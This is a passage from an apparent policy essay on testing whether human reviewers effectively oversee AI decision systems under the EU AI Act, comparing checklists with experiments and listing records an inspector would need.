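It is less clear what should happen when review fails the test. Walter's paper proposes limiting or prohibiting human review in such cases. An article in The Parliament Magazine, which calls for compulsory randomised trials, would instead bar any AI system whose biases reviewers can't prevent. The two proposals could lead to opposite outcomes for the same system. At the benefits agency, careful review of the more accurate AI would add errors overall, so removing the reviewers makes sense. But if the AI's errors all fell on one ethnic group, withdrawing the system would make more sense. A legal test would have to cover both the number of errors and who suffers from them.

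The EU didn't adopt either proposal. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can "effectively" oversee them, but it doesn't require anyone to measure whether they do.

### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists and experiments as ways for an inspector to judge whether human review is effective. With a checklist, the inspector might check whether the reviewer has been trained, knows about overreliance and has a stop button. A checklist is cheap, but a company could tick every box and still have reviewers who miss most errors. In an experiment, reviewers would work with the system for a set time while researchers recorded how many bad outputs they noticed and corrected.

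Large organisations should be able to run experiments on their review process, even though these cost money and require skills that many companies lack. The benefits agency could find out whether its checks work by testing its reviewers with planted errors. This would cost about £1,050, roughly a quarter of what it spends each month on checking doubtful drafts.

A company that hires ten people a year could instead ask its reviewers to work through a ready-made set of cases from the supplier or a trade association, which might take a day. Reviewers would probably do better on these cases than in normal work, where errors are rarer, so a bad result would be stronger evidence than a good one.

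Langer and colleagues also point out that some decisions have no agreed right answer. Fairness has several definitions, and a system can't satisfy all of them at once. But an organisation can often test something narrower. It could give two groups of reviewers the same job application, with a man's name for one group and a woman's for the other, and compare how often they override the AI. This would show whether the reviewers treated the two names differently, though not which applicant deserved the job.

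Test results may also not carry over from one workplace to another, or from one version of an AI system to the next. This is a good reason not to accept a supplier's single laboratory study as evidence for every customer, but a weaker reason to prefer checklists to tests, because checklist results carry over no better. The EDPS recommends reconsidering the whole oversight procedure when a system changes. An organisation could repeat a small test then, and also when it shortens the time per case or replaces many of its reviewers.

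Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, using experiments where a checklist doesn't give a clear answer. I would give the checklist even less weight. If reviewers have no authority to override the AI, an inspector can fail the company without running an experiment. But a perfect checklist score shouldn't be enough to pass a company that makes thousands of serious decisions a month.

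### Waiting for technical standards

European standards bodies are supposed to turn Article 14 into standards that companies can follow. If an AI system meets a "harmonised standard" that the EU has officially published, regulators presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements. In 2025, Langer and colleagues reported that the European bodies CEN and CENELEC were developing a "trustworthiness framework" that would cover human oversight. An international standard on the same subject, ISO/IEC 42105, was still a committee draft.

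The work has taken longer than planned. The July 2026 regulation cites late standards as one of the main reasons for postponing the AI Act's requirements, and asks the Commission to make sure supporting material is ready in time.

Even finished standards may not help reviewers much, because they mainly cover how makers design systems, while the organisations that use the systems decide how much time a reviewer gets and what happens to one who disagrees. But the July regulation also adds Article 26 to the subjects on which the Commission must issue guidelines. Those guidelines could mention caseloads and targets, as the ICO and EDPS already do. The regulation sets no deadline for the Article 26 guidelines.

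### Records for an inspector

No law demands everything on this list, but together these records would let an inspector judge whether the benefits agency's reviewers can do their job:

- **Coverage:** which decisions a person reviews, which the AI makes alone, and the legal basis for those.
- **Authority:** who the reviewers are, what training they have had, and a job description that lets them override the AI.
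- **Workload:** the time allowed for each draft and the number each reviewer handled on each day.
- **Incentives:** pay schemes, targets, rankings, and any disciplinary action that followed an override or an approval.
- **Instructions:** every dated version, including what to escalate.
- **Decisions:** the AI's draft, the reviewer's decision, and the fact and document behind it, for approvals as well as overrides.
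- **Test results:** catch rates and wrong reversals, separately for refusals and grants, with the version of the AI that reviewers were checking.
- **Independent checks:** results of blind second reviews and appeals, and who appointed the people who carried them out.
- **Repairs:** faults that reviewers reported, and what the agency or its supplier did about them.

The inspector should choose which case files to examine, since the agency would offer its best ones. Comparing records with each other is also useful. If the log shows that someone approved 300 drafts in a seven-hour day, they spent at most 84 seconds on each on average, and the inspector should ask why they took so much less than the six minutes per draft that the agency's policy allows.
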